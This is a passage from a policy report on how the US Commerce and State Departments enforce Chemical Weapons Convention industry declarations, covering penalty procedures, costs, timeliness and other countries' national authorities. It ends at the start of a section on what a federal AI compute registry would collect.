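The penalty process begins with BIS's Office of Export Enforcement, which also investigates illegal exports. When the office thinks it has found a violation, its director may send the company a letter of intent to charge. The letter comes with a draft Notice of Violation and Assessment (NOVA), which is the formal complaint, and a proposed order stating the penalty. The company then has a set period to discuss a settlement. The letter does not open a case, so a company that settles at this stage does not go before a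 judge.

If the company does not respond or asks for formal proceedings, BIS requests a NOVA from the Secretary of State. Under both departments' rules, the Secretary "will" issue one if the request complies with the law. The rules also use "will" for approving settlements. At these points, State therefore seems to check the legality of what BIS proposes more than it decides independently whether a case is worth bringing.

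The rules also give State no procedure for starting a case unless BIS requests one. Both departments publish a telephone number for reporting violations, but someone who called State would still depend on BIS to pursue a penalty.

Once the Secretary has issued the NOVA, Commerce's lawyers deliver it to the company. They also argue the case on behalf of the State Department, which is formally the party to it.

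The Act gives the company 15 days from the date of the NOVA to request a hearing, and State's rule does the same. Commerce's rule gives it 15 business days from the postmark. If the NOVA is dated and postmarked Monday 13 September 2027, the deadline is 28 September under the Act but 4 October under Commerce's rule. The earlier date is much safer. If the company misses the deadline, the Secretary signs the proposed order, and the company cannot appeal it.

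If the company requests a hearing on 28 September, it must submit a written answer by 28 October. Any allegation the company does not deny in its answer counts as admitted, and it generally loses any defence it leaves out.

An administrative law judge, who hears disputes within the executive branch, then holds a hearing, normally in Washington. Witnesses testify under oath and both sides can question them, but the judge does not have to follow the courts' rules of evidence. The government has to show that a violation is more likely than not. If it succeeds, the judge decides the penalty, taking into account:

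- the nature and seriousness of the violation;
- how far the company was to blame and whether it had earlier violations;
- whether it can pay and stay in business;
- whether it has an internal compliance program.

The judge's decision becomes final after 30 days unless the Secretary of State changes or cancels it. Either side can ask for a review within the first seven days if, for example, it thinks the judge misread the law or set an arbitrary penalty. The Secretary has three days to accept or decline, and need not give reasons for declining. If neither side asks, the Secretary can still announce a review within 10 days of the judge's decision.

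When the Secretary agrees to a review, the two sides have 10 days to file arguments and five more to reply. These steps can use up 25 of the 30 days, which nobody can extend. Commerce must also read the arguments and recommend a decision to the Secretary within the 30 days. Commerce's role in the recommendation is awkward for the company, because Commerce's lawyers have just argued the case against it. The Secretary can reject the recommendation, but may have only a few days to consider it.

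A company that still objects has 30 days from the final order to appeal to a federal court of appeals, in Washington, D.C., or in a circuit where it is based or does business. If it neither appeals nor pays, the government can sue for the money with interest, and the company can no longer argue that the order was wrong. The government can also deduct the penalty from anything it owes the company, which would be an easy way to collect from a federal contractor.

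The two sides can settle at any point while the case is before the judge, but the Secretary of State has to approve the agreement. A settlement is final, but it does not protect the company from prosecution, because neither BIS nor State has authority over criminal charges.

### Prison and court orders

A person who knowingly violates section 306 or 405 commits a crime punishable by a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The civil standard has similar wording and also requires willfulness, but prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Justice Department can prosecute in addition to a civil penalty case or instead of one. A plant manager deciding whether to ignore BIS's letters would probably worry more about a possible criminal record than about a $9,624 penalty that the company would pay.

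Under section 502, the government can also ask a federal district court to stop a violation or to order a company to do what the Act requires. The power to order compliance does not depend on willfulness, so a court could make a company file even if it had merely forgotten or sincerely believed the rules did not cover its plant. This remedy suits the treaty better than a fine does, because the United States owes data to the OPCW. A court order is also harder to ignore, because a company that disobeyed one would risk being held in contempt, for which judges can impose much larger fines.

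Under its Convention enforcement rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security cannot bar a company from exporting because it missed a declaration. That sanction requires a conviction for a chemical weapons crime under section 229. For companies that sell abroad, losing the right to export could cost far more than any civil penalty for not filing.

### Illegal imports

Importers can be in more serious trouble for a missed form. With narrow exceptions, a company may import a Schedule 1 chemical only if it meets all of these conditions:

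- the chemical comes from another member of the Convention;
- it is for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes;
- the type and quantity fit that purpose;
- the company notified BIS at least 45 days before the import.

With similar exceptions, companies may import Schedule 2 chemicals only from members of the Convention.

These restrictions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the NOVA procedure does not apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers violations to the Justice Department, which can bring a civil or criminal case in court. The State Department has no formal part in the decision.

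Commerce's rule requires willfulness for a criminal conviction over an import, but not for a civil penalty. An importer that forgot to send the 45-day notice could therefore be fined, while a manufacturer that forgot its annual declaration would not be. The distinction makes sense if the notice is meant to let the government stop a dangerous shipment, because a late notice is then useless. A late declaration, however, still gives the OPCW most of the information it needs.

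The maximum penalties for illegal imports in Part 719 are out of date. It lists a civil penalty of $50,000 for each illegal import and a prison term of 10 years for a willful one. Congress raised the maximum prison term to 20 years in March 2006, and in October 2007 it raised the civil maximum to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Illegal exports fall under separate Commerce and State rules with their own penalties.

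### Missing the status-change deadline

The consequence is much milder for a UDOC producer that misses the December deadline for the "Change in Inspection Status" form. Its site remains subject to routine inspection for about 90 more days, until the United States sends its new national declaration to the OPCW.

A visit in those three months is unlikely, given the national cap of 20 inspections a year. But this consequence follows automatically, and BIS doesn't have to prove willfulness or ask State to open a case.

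### The public record of penalties

Section 719.20 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations requires the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to post the charges, answers, settlements and final orders from closed cases on its website. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations Violations* lists just one case, against GEOMET Technologies, with an order dated 24 March 2011.

The case involved both filings and records, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to the Congress for Fiscal Year 2011*. BIS accused GEOMET of willfully failing to declare that it had:

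- stored a toxic Schedule 1 chemical;
- produced and consumed a Schedule 1 precursor;
- consumed a Schedule 2 precursor.

BIS also accused GEOMET of failing to keep records on both Schedule 1 chemicals. Five of the eight charges concerned filings and three concerned records. GEOMET settled with BIS and the State Department for $35,000.

At the time the maximum was $5,000 per violation, or $40,000 for the eight charges, so GEOMET paid seven eighths of what a judge could have imposed. BIS and State evidently did not treat the case as trivial. But the low maximum kept the penalty small compared with those in BIS's other cases. In the same year, Vytran LLC paid $28,000 for a single unlicensed export to a Chinese research academy. BIS's investigations that year led to about $8.5 million in administrative penalties across 47 cases, mostly over exports.

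The public list is probably complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises on its website to keep documents for only five years, so older cases could have disappeared. But GEOMET was also the only entry when an archive copied the list in February 2013, and its case number, CWCR-1, suggests that it was the first. A later version of the site shows GEOMET beside a list of 96 cases from January 2007 to May 2025 about foreign boycotts, another area that BIS polices. BIS therefore does not seem to remove old cases, and it has kept adding new ones in other areas.

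Warning letters are harder to count, because the posting rule does not cover them. BIS issued 227 in fiscal year 2011, but its annual report gives no separate figure for chemical filings. Most of the letters were probably about exports, like most of the penalty cases.

One penalty case in a quarter century could mean that nearly all companies comply, or that BIS rarely discovers the ones that don't. Many companies had the chance to make mistakes, since BIS received filings from 569 facilities and trading companies in fiscal year 2011 alone. The willfulness standard probably explains part of the record. BIS often cannot show that a late filer acted willfully until it has sent a reminder, and the company can usually avoid a case by filing then. The small penalties also give two departments little reason to spend months on a hearing. But neither these explanations nor a list of closed cases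 shows how many companies have never filed and never heard from BIS.

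## How well has the divided system worked, and what does it cost?

The United States sent the OPCW its first declarations on private industry almost three years late, and a dispute between State and Commerce caused about six months of that delay. In recent years the country has met every annual deadline. This is good evidence that the program works, but weak evidence that splitting it between two departments helps. Commerce puts its own cost at a little under $1 million a year, and an inspection costs the average company about $12,000.

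### The late start

Members had to submit their initial declarations within 30 days of the Convention taking effect, so the American ones were due in late May 1997. The United States was in technical noncompliance until the industry part arrived in April 2000, according to *Chemical and biological weapon*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A 2006 publication by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives March. April is more likely, because companies had until 30 March to file and Commerce then had to process what they sent. BIS may have used the date it passed the first filings to State.

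Once the rules were in place, the two departments kept to their timetable. They had planned to submit the most sensitive declarations by 28 April and admit inspectors in May, the Arms Control Association reported. OPCW inspectors finished their first visit to an American company before the members' annual conference opened on 15 May. But the first submission was incomplete. It covered 84 inspectable sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals, while Commerce was still processing declarations from an estimated 475 producers of other organic chemicals, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000).

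Other members had resented the delay. The OPCW carried out 202 industry inspections from 1997 to 1999, none of them at an American company. *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control* (Levy 1999) reported that European governments protested that their countries had received nearly 60 percent of the inspections in 1998. Members also insisted that inspectors visit American plants before returning to plants elsewhere, which complicated the OPCW's budget for 2000. In June 1999, the Director-General expected only a "token rate" of industry inspections for the rest of the year, although his inspectors could have handled two or three a week.

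The delay also gave other governments an excuse to resist inspections. Countries with large chemical industries had tried to limit inspections of their own plants while the United States had none, according to Kelle (2000) in *The CWC at Three*. Many delegates at the May 2000 conference welcomed the American declaration, and Kelle expected the gap in inspections to close by about the end of 2001.

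Industry inspections worldwide rose from 80 in 1999 to 140 in 2000, but the American declaration explains only part of the increase. The OPCW made 48 of the 140 inspections at UDOC plants, which the Convention first opened to inspectors in May 2000.

The divided system was responsible for only part of this delay. Without the six-month dispute, the declarations would still have been more than two years late. Of the roughly 36 months between the Convention taking effect and the April submission, Congress took the first 18 to pass the Act. The executive order took another eight, including the dispute. Writing the rules took six months, and collecting and processing the first filings took about four.

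Levy blamed the delay on a "bureaucratic logjam" and a lack of focus in the Clinton administration, and said that industry had not resisted. That explanation fits the later stages better than the first 18 months, when the government had no law to carry out. The dispute was also about which department would do which job. It shows that departments can be slow to agree on how to divide the work, but not that they work badly together afterwards.

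### What BIS handles in a year

BIS's 2025 request to keep using its forms, the *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*, gives the program's current size as 654 filings from companies. The last column shows how long BIS estimates each filing takes to prepare.

| Filing | Number | Estimated hours each |
|---|---|---|
| UDOC annual declaration | 363 | 5.3 |
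| UDOC "No Changes" form | 129 | 5.1 |
| Schedule 3 declaration or report | 86 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 declaration or report | 64 | 11.9 |
| UDOC "Change in Inspection Status" form | 6 | 5.1 |
| Advance notice of a Schedule 1 shipment | 4 | 0.17 |
| Schedule 1 report | 2 | 10.6 |
| Total | 654 | |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's own totals are higher and easy to misread. It counts 675 filings, but 21 of these are inspections. It then adds an estimated 50 requests for information about a company's compliance, for a total of 725. Its public notice that March, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), calls these 725 "respondents". One company can account for several of these submissions, inspections and requests, so the number of companies must be lower.

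The figure of 50 requests is an estimate because BIS has no electronic tool for tracking them. This gap matters because asking companies directly is one of the few ways BIS can find those that should have filed.

The number of filings seems to have changed little in two decades. In September 2002, Steve Goldman, whose Commerce office processed them, put the total at more than 700 declarations a year. Before ratification, Commerce had forecast about 2,000 plant sites, but only 569 facilities and trading companies filed in fiscal year 2011. Most of the error was in the number of UDOC producers. The Bureau of Export Administration had expected about 140 firms to file on scheduled chemicals, close to the 152 declarations and reports on them in the table, though some firms file more than one.

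Three full-time employees process the filings. The 492 annual declarations from UDOC producers, including the "No Changes" forms, are due on 28 February. In 2025, State sent the national declaration to the OPCW on 28 March. If every producer filed on the last day, each employee would have to check about eight declarations per working day. That is manageable for a short form, but it leaves little time to verify the figures.

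BIS hosted 35 inspections between May 2000 and September 2002, or about 15 a year. The total reached 67 by February 2006 and 100 by about January 2009, so the pace fell to roughly 10 a year. The 21 inspections in the 2025 filing are about a tenth of the 200 that the OPCW carried out worldwide in 2024. At least one of the 21 must have been at a Schedule 2 site, because the national cap allows only 20 at Schedule 3 and UDOC sites combined, and private industry has no declared Schedule 1 facilities.

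### What the government spends

BIS estimates that the program costs Commerce $943,572 a year. Declarations account for $424,221 of this and inspections for $519,351, or $24,731 each.

BIS calculated the figure for declarations by pricing three full-time jobs at $56.52 an hour, the starting pay for a mid-level federal grade, then adding 20 percent for overhead and $1,000 for printing. BIS says the estimate includes network and software support but lists no separate amount for it. The true cost is higher if the employees are more senior or the computer system has its own budget.

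The inspection figure, $943,572, is better evidence because BIS took it from what it had reported to Congress about actual visits. It covers the Host Team's salaries and travel, equipment for the team and the inspectors, and the FBI's costs, so not all of it is Commerce's spending. The amount varies with the type of plant because a Schedule 2 inspection can last four or five days, while one at a UDOC plant typically takes two.

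The $944,000 total leaves out the State Department's work and the investigators and lawyers who would work on a penalty case. The cost to the whole government is therefore higher, and the estimate cannot show whether using two departments costs more than using one.

### What companies spend

BIS estimates that companies spend 15,815 hours a year on the program, worth $893,863, but this estimate is probably much too high. Inspections account for more than three quarters of the estimated hours, although only 21 sites were inspected.

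BIS assumes that each inspection takes a company 577 hours, which would cost about $32,600 at BIS's rate of $56.52 an hour. Yet BIS reports that the average inspected company spent $11,928, including preparation and paperwork. For 577 hours of work, that is about $21 an hour, which is implausibly low for the engineers, managers and lawyers who prepare for a visit.

A footnote in the *Supporting Statement* suggests an explanation by tracing the 577 hours to mock inspections held at one Schedule 1 and one Schedule 2 facility before the regulations took effect. These are the most demanding classes, while most real inspections are probably at UDOC plants. But elsewhere BIS describes the hours as an average of what companies reported, so their origin is unclear.

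The $11,928 figure is more reliable because inspected companies must report their costs to BIS. If it is right, the 21 inspections cost companies about $250,000 in all. Adding the cost of the estimated hours for filings and compliance requests brings the total to about $460,000, roughly half of BIS's figure.

The estimated hours per filing also have a weak basis. They come from a field test with nine companies, held before the program began and before online filing. Only four companies tested the UDOC forms, and only two tested the Schedule 3 forms. For Schedules 1 and 2, BIS took the average time per page of the UDOC form and multiplied it by the number of pages in those forms. BIS estimates that the "No Changes" form saves a company only 12 minutes, because someone still has to gather the same records.

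The table separates the counts from the estimates.

| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 654 | Count |
| Inspections | 21 | Count |
| Government cost per inspection | $24,731 | Average from reports to Congress |
| Company cost per inspection | $11,928 | Average from companies' own reports |
| Commerce's cost for declarations | $424,221 | Formula using standard pay |
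| Requests about compliance | 50 | BIS's estimate |
| Company hours per UDOC declaration | 5.3 | Field test with four companies |
| Company hours per inspection | 577 | Apparently two mock inspections |

Even the reported costs may not be comparable, because BIS asks companies to list staff time, legal fees and lost production separately but does not require it. The costs reported by the first seven companies inspected ranged from $6,000 to $107,000, partly because the companies included different items, according to *Arms Control* (2000), testimony by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The current average is near the bottom of that range, but this does not prove that inspections have become cheaper, since the first ones probably took place at more sensitive sites.

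The average also leaves out the income a small company loses when its staff are taken away from work that earns money. BIS acknowledges such indirect costs but does not estimate them. Outsiders would have trouble checking its averages, because they come from the president's annual reports to Congress. Those reports are unpublished, although the U.S. Code requires an unclassified version of each.

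Other evidence suggests that the burden is light. GAO found that the first seven companies could generally protect their trade secrets, and it found no case of harmful publicity. Companies have asked for and received only two facility agreements since the program began, and more would presumably want one if they found inspections threatening. But since 2011, the OPCW's members have let Schedule 2 sites go without an agreement case by case, which made it easier for companies not to seek one.

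### Do American declarations now arrive on time?

The American submission dates in the table come from two OPCW reports, *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) and *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). These dates are for declarations covering Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants and, for past activities, UDOC plants.

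| Declaration | Deadline | US submission |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2023 | 30 March 2024 | 29 March 2024 |
| Plans for 2025 | 1 November 2024 | 31 October 2024 |
| Activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 28 March 2025 |
| Plans for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 29 October 2025 |

The United States also met the deadline of 31 March 2026 for its activities in 2025. Its record is better than average, since only 68 of the 88 countries that declared activities for 2023 (77 percent) were on time. The OPCW counts a whole submission as on time if any part of it arrives before the deadline, which makes some countries look more punctual than they were. This rule doesn't affect the four American submissions in the table, because every part of them was early.

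But two of the four declarations arrived only one day before the deadline, and the other two only three days before. A lost file or a few days' illness in a small office could have made any of them late.

The United States also submitted its declarations on Schedule 1 facilities on time, but they do not test the link between Commerce and State. Private industry has no declared Schedule 1 facilities, so the information must come from government sites, mainly the Defense Department's. State sent the OPCW its declaration on these facilities for 2024 eleven days before the rest.

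Punctuality also does not show that a declaration is accurate or complete.

### The yearly inquiry into harm

The Secretary of Commerce also has to certify every year that the Convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming American chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms. The Senate required this certification from the president in condition 9 of its 1997 resolution, and President George W. Bush delegated the task to the Secretary in 2004.

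The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invites public comments before each certification. For 2024, it published *Impact of the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) on 9 December and gave companies until 8 January to reply. It asked them to describe and quantify any harm.

The inquiry is a poor measure of the whole program's burden because it covers only Schedule 1 chemicals, for which BIS's 2025 filing lists two annual reports and four shipment notices. The hundreds of companies that make UDOCs have no reason to respond to it.

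The inquiry could still detect harm that filings cannot show. A drug company might have dropped a promising process because it involved a Schedule 1 chemical as an intermediate. That company would have nothing to declare, and BIS would learn of the problem only if somebody wrote in. The lack of declared private facilities could mean that the rules discourage such work, or that few companies want to do it. Commerce also has a potential conflict of interest, because it certifies that rules it wrote and enforces do no significant harm.

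### Does the division itself help?

The punctual declarations show that the United States can pass files from Commerce to State and still meet its deadlines, but not that two departments do the job better than one. Britain, which has its National Authority in a single ministry, submitted its declarations on 2024 activities on 18 March 2025, ten days before the United States finished. This isn't strong evidence for a single ministry, since Britain probably has fewer plants to declare.

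Good relations with industry are a weak argument for giving the work to Commerce, which may have preserved the chemical industry's goodwill but did not create it. The industry began helping negotiators in the 1970s, long before Commerce had the job, and it hosted trial inspections and lobbied for ratification. Levy contrasted this with the pharmaceutical industry. In the early 1990s, Russian delegations got wide access to two American commercial sites despite the companies' concerns, as part of an exchange of visits over biological weapons. No secrets appear to have leaked, but the pharmaceutical industry concluded that it could not rely on the government to protect its information.

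Some faults in the program don't come from dividing it between two departments. In 2000, the OPCW's members agreed that companies should declare mixtures containing more than 30 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical, starting in 2002. Kelle thought they had chosen the late start to give the United States time to change its law. The Act's cut-off for Schedule 3 is still 80 percent, and neither department can lower it without Congress.

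The clearest continuing drawback of the division is that companies must follow two sets of rules that differ on the size of penalties and the deadline for requesting a hearing. The differences are small and easy to fix, but they have lasted for years, which suggests that nobody regularly compares the two texts.

Independent auditors have given less attention to the relationship between the departments than to the program's effects on companies and other countries. GAO's 2000 testimony covered the experience of inspected companies. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004) examined whether member states were meeting the Convention's requirements, how well the OPCW was carrying out inspections, and how Russia was destroying its stockpile. A direct test of how the departments work together would measure how often State returns a declaration to Commerce for correction, or how long it takes to approve a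 change to Commerce's rules.

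## Where do other countries place their national authority?

Britain and Austria give nearly all of the national authority's work to one ministry. Germany, Japan and Switzerland divide it between departments, as the United States does. Botswana has a single authority for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. Article VII of the Convention leaves the choice to each member. No study appears to have tested whether any of these arrangements produces more punctual or more accurate declarations, so the comparison shows only that each is feasible.

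### Britain: one ministry for nearly everything

The UK National Authority is an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). It compiles the national declaration, sends it to the OPCW, handles all inspections and licenses Schedule 1 chemicals, according to DESNZ's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance*. Its inspection work covers defence sites as well as chemical plants, according to the ministry's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*. In the United States, by contrast, Commerce has no role at Defense Department sites.

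The main exception is export licences, which the Department for Business and Trade issues, although the National Authority has to approve those for Schedule 1 chemicals. So even Britain splits the Convention's industry work and export licensing between two departments, while the United States keeps both in BIS.

Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* gives the powers to "the Secretary of State", which in British law means any minister with that title. The government can therefore move the National Authority to another ministry without amending the Act, whereas an American president could not move the role out of the State Department without Congress. The British guidance does not explain why the energy ministry has the job.

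The National Authority deals with about 350 organisations a year. The table combines figures from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) and its *Annual Report for 2025*, published in July 2026. An organisation can appear in more than one row.

| Category | Organisations declaring in 2024 | Organisations declaring in 2025 | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
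|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Schedule 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Schedule 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UDOC | 69 | 66 | 6 | 3 |
| Schedule 2 and 3 activity below the thresholds | 257 | 253 | None | None |
| Old chemical weapons | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 | 1 |

The number of British producers of unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs) has fallen by more than half since 1998, when 153 organisations declared. Most of the British National Authority's filings now come from organisations below the Convention's thresholds, because Britain requires a declaration from anyone who makes or trades any quantity of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical. American companies below the thresholds file nothing. Britain adds the small amounts together and gives the OPCW only the totals.

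When the OPCW announces an inspection, the National Authority phones the company immediately. It normally sends two DESNZ officials and a technical adviser from the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to the UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). They try to give the inspectors everything they legitimately need while protecting the company's secrets and limiting disruption. BIS's Host Team has the same two jobs, so the potential conflict between them does not come from how the United States divides the work.

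Under section 25 of the British Act, the Secretary of State can authorise inspectors to enter a site without a judge's warrant, and nobody can challenge the authorisation in court until the inspection is over. Police officers may use reasonable force to help. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors, or refuses a request from the escorts without a reasonable excuse, commits a crime punishable by a fine. These rules make a British inspection much harder to delay than an American one. The difference comes from the Fourth Amendment and Congress's choices, not from where each country put its National Authority.

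Britain is also stricter about missing information. The Secretary of State can serve a notice on anyone demanding information, and can make regulations requiring people who probably have relevant information to identify themselves. A person who fails to comply "without reasonable excuse" commits an offence, and knowingly giving a false answer can lead to two years in prison. A company that forgot to file would owe nothing in the United States but might be guilty of an offence in Britain.

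DESNZ can prosecute, but only a court can convict and impose a fine. Outside Scotland, prosecutions for most offences under the Act need the Secretary of State's consent. The most serious weapons offences instead need the consent of a government law officer (the Attorney General in England and Wales).

The ministry's guidance gives three examples of past prosecutions under this Act and other laws. They involved a plot with the poison ricin, the production of a chemical weapon and an export without a licence. None was for a missing declaration. The list is not complete, but nothing in it suggests that a single ministry punishes late filers more often than BIS and State do.

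### Germany: a foreign ministry and an export-control office

Germany's arrangement is the closest to the American one. Its Foreign Office is the National Authority, and its export-control office, BAFA, handles industry under the supervision of the economy ministry. According to BAFA's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, companies send their declarations to the office twice a year, and the office checks them and escorts the inspectors.

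But BAFA sends the industry data directly to the OPCW in The Hague, while BIS has to go through the State Department. The German government gave its reasons in a bill to revise its chemical weapons law, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (2023). The bill expressly authorised BAFA to use the OPCW's secure data system without a "detour" through the Foreign Office. BAFA was already doing this, and the bill gave the practice a clearer legal basis.

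The bill also lets BAFA contact other countries' National Authorities directly when their trade figures disagree with Germany's, though it normally needs the consent of the company that filed the figures. The government argued that direct contact keeps the information among those who need it, since BAFA does not have to approach the OPCW first.

The government wanted the agency with the most expertise to escort inspectors, so BAFA leads at routine industry inspections. The Bundeswehr Verification Centre, an arms control office of the German armed forces, leads at most others, such as those of old chemical weapons. If another country requested a challenge inspection, the Foreign Office would decide whether it was mainly military or civilian. The Centre would lead a military one and BAFA a civilian one, and the other agency would normally send at least one person. If a mainly military inspection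 also reached a private company, BAFA would take over there.

The bill also ended the option of inspections without escorts, because experience had shown that escorts were always necessary. German officials discussed the new duties with the chemical industry's trade association while the government was drafting the bill.

BAFA has more independent power than BIS in some respects. It can fine companies itself, without asking the Foreign Office to open a case. The bill caps these fines at €50,000 for one group of violations and €20,000 for the rest, and leaves serious violations to the criminal courts. BAFA also receives claims for compensation if an OPCW employee leaks a secret from an industry declaration, whereas an American company with a takings claim has to notify the State Department.

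The Foreign Office has more influence over the rules than these powers suggest. It led the work on the bill, and it can issue detailed rules on record-keeping if the economy ministry agrees. Germany therefore gives its foreign ministry more of the drafting and less of the day-to-day administration than the United States does.

| Country | Deals with the OPCW | Collects company data | Escorts inspectors at private plants | Punishes companies |
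|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | DESNZ | DESNZ | DESNZ, with a defence laboratory adviser | Criminal courts, after a prosecution that usually needs a minister's consent |
| Germany | Foreign Office, but BAFA sends industry data | BAFA | BAFA | BAFA for lesser violations, criminal courts for serious ones |
| United States | State | BIS | BIS, with an FBI agent | State, in cases that BIS brings; criminal courts |

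### Japan, Switzerland and Austria

Japan also separates diplomacy from industry. The OPCW lists the foreign ministry's Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions Division as Japan's contact. *Chemical Weapons*, a site published by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains how industry declarations and inspections work, so companies very likely deal with METI. The Japanese government created the site partly to help officials in developing countries' National Authorities, which suggests that it considers its industry system a useful example.

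Japan's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) has separate chapters on companies' notifications, international inspections and criminal penalties, according to the table of contents in Japanese Law Translation's version. As in Britain, it would be up to the courts to punish a company under the criminal provisions.

In Switzerland, an internal government working group serves as the National Authority, but scientists do part of the work. Companies send their declarations to Spiez Laboratory, the government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. According to the Swiss rules published by Lexaris, the laboratory sets the filing deadlines, creates the forms and compiles the data. It also checks the declarations under instructions from SECO, the economic affairs secretariat. The rules do not give a reason for this arrangement,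 but a laboratory has an obvious advantage in judging whether a declared chemical and its stated use make sense. Britain gets similar expertise by bringing a defence scientist to inspections.

Austria's arrangement is closer to Britain's. Section 47 of its foreign trade law makes the economy minister the National Authority, responsible for collecting the data, sending declarations to the OPCW and taking part in inspections (JUSLINE, *§ 47 AußWG 2011 Nationale Behörde*, 2011). Putting these duties in a foreign trade law links the Convention to trade controls without needing a separate authority in the foreign ministry.

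An economic or export-control body does much of the industry work in Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Austria and the United States. This supports the view that Commerce was a natural choice in 1999. Other countries' practice gives less support to making State the National Authority, because Austria and Britain manage without giving that role to their foreign ministries.

### One authority for several kinds of weapon

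Botswana's law establishes a Chemical, Biological, Nuclear and Radiological Weapons Management Authority, run by a board. The list of sections in Botswana Laws' *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* includes one on the "continuation" of the Chemical Weapons Management Authority, so the country seems to have started with an authority for chemical weapons and then expanded its responsibilities.

A likely reason for the expansion, though the list doesn't include one, is that a country with few declarable plants would struggle to justify a separate office for each treaty. The same staff could collect declarations, accompany inspectors and protect confidential information under several treaties. They would still need different technical knowledge for each, since someone who can judge a chemical plant's declaration may know little about nuclear material.

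A country can also combine work on different treaties at the diplomatic level only, as Japan does. Its foreign ministry has one division for biological and chemical weapons, while a different ministry handles the chemical industry. This keeps the diplomats' knowledge of related treaties in one office without requiring them to check factory records.

### Does the choice affect declarations?

Punctuality is the easiest thing to compare. DESNZ reported that Britain met every deadline in 2024 and 2025. The table shows how many days before the deadline each country submitted its declarations on Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants. The declarations of past activities also cover UDOC plants.

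| Declaration | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Activities in 2023 | 11 days early | 1 day early |
| Plans for 2025 | 38 days early | 1 day early |
| Activities in 2024 | 13 days early | 3 days early |
| Plans for 2026 | 39 days early | 3 days early |

Britain was much earlier every time, as one would expect if passing files between departments took time. But it also had far fewer plants to declare, with 66 UDOC producers in 2025 compared with 492 annual UDOC filings in the United States.

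The number of UDOC plants can't explain the gap in the autumn, because the declarations on plans don't cover those plants. In both years, the United States submitted its plans about eight weeks after the companies' September deadline. The handover from Commerce to State may be one cause. Officials may also be working to the Convention's deadline, since the Convention doesn't reward countries for submitting early. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of the model from their other differences.

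Other countries' claims that they submit their declarations on time add little evidence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has done so and had received 710 inspections by March 2025. The claim about declarations is the government's assessment of itself, and the number of inspections mostly reflects the size of a country's chemical industry and its former weapons programmes.

Accuracy is harder to judge. DESNZ reported no unresolved issues from any inspection in 2024 or 2025, but such issues are rare everywhere. At the worldwide rate for 2024, Britain's 13 inspections of chemical facilities over the two years would have produced fewer than one unresolved issue on average, so a typical country would probably have had a clean record too.

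Mismatched trade figures may not be a better test, because they often come from differences between national rules rather than mistakes. The Deutscher Bundestag bill gives different quantity thresholds and concentration limits as examples. Suppose three British companies each sell 20 tons of triethanolamine to a different American importer. Britain would count all 60 tons in its national total, but none of the importers would reach the American threshold of 30 tons, so the two countries' figures would differ even though every company had obeyed the law.

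The OPCW gives National Authorities several chances to compare their methods. Officials from Britain, Germany, the United States and 13 other countries discussed mismatched trade figures in Madrid in October 2024, according to the OPCW's *Update on Events Organised by the Technical Secretariat* (2025). The following month, representatives of 128 member states met in The Hague, where the main topics included legislation, customs and the same discrepancies. The OPCW also arranges exchange visits, such as one by Kenyan officials to India. But the update does not compare the results of different models of National Authority.

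A researcher could make a better comparison using the submission dates that the OPCW already publishes for each country. The researcher would classify each National Authority by model, then compare countries with similar numbers of plants over several years. Countries that moved their National Authority from one ministry to another would also be useful to study, because their industry and laws would stay roughly the same. Submission dates measure only punctuality. To measure accuracy, the researcher would also need to know how many errors inspectors found in each country's declarations and how many plants had failed to declare.

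## What would a federal compute registry collect, and who has been proposed to run it?

A useful federal compute registry would collect the owner, location and capacity of each large AI cluster, along with details of its chips, network speed, power supply and major users. BIS came closest to creating one in September 2024, when it proposed quarterly filings from companies that build or acquire the largest clusters. Four months later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major AI bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The bills' main duties fall on companies that develop AI models, but a company can own a huge cluster without developing any.

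### What a filing might contain

A cluster is a group of computers with links fast enough to let them work together on one task, such as training an AI model. The 2023 executive order that led to the BIS proposal required reports on only a cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Officials could list clusters from those reports, but they would need more information to check that the list was right.

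| Item | Why officials would want it | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | To know who is responsible, including any foreign parent company | Company and property records |
| Site | To know where an inspector would go | Building permits, satellite images |
| Number and type of chips | To calculate how fast the cluster can compute | Chip makers' sales records |
| Network speed | To judge whether the chips can work together on one large model | Equipment orders |
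| Electric power | To estimate the largest number of chips the site could run | The utility's meter readings |
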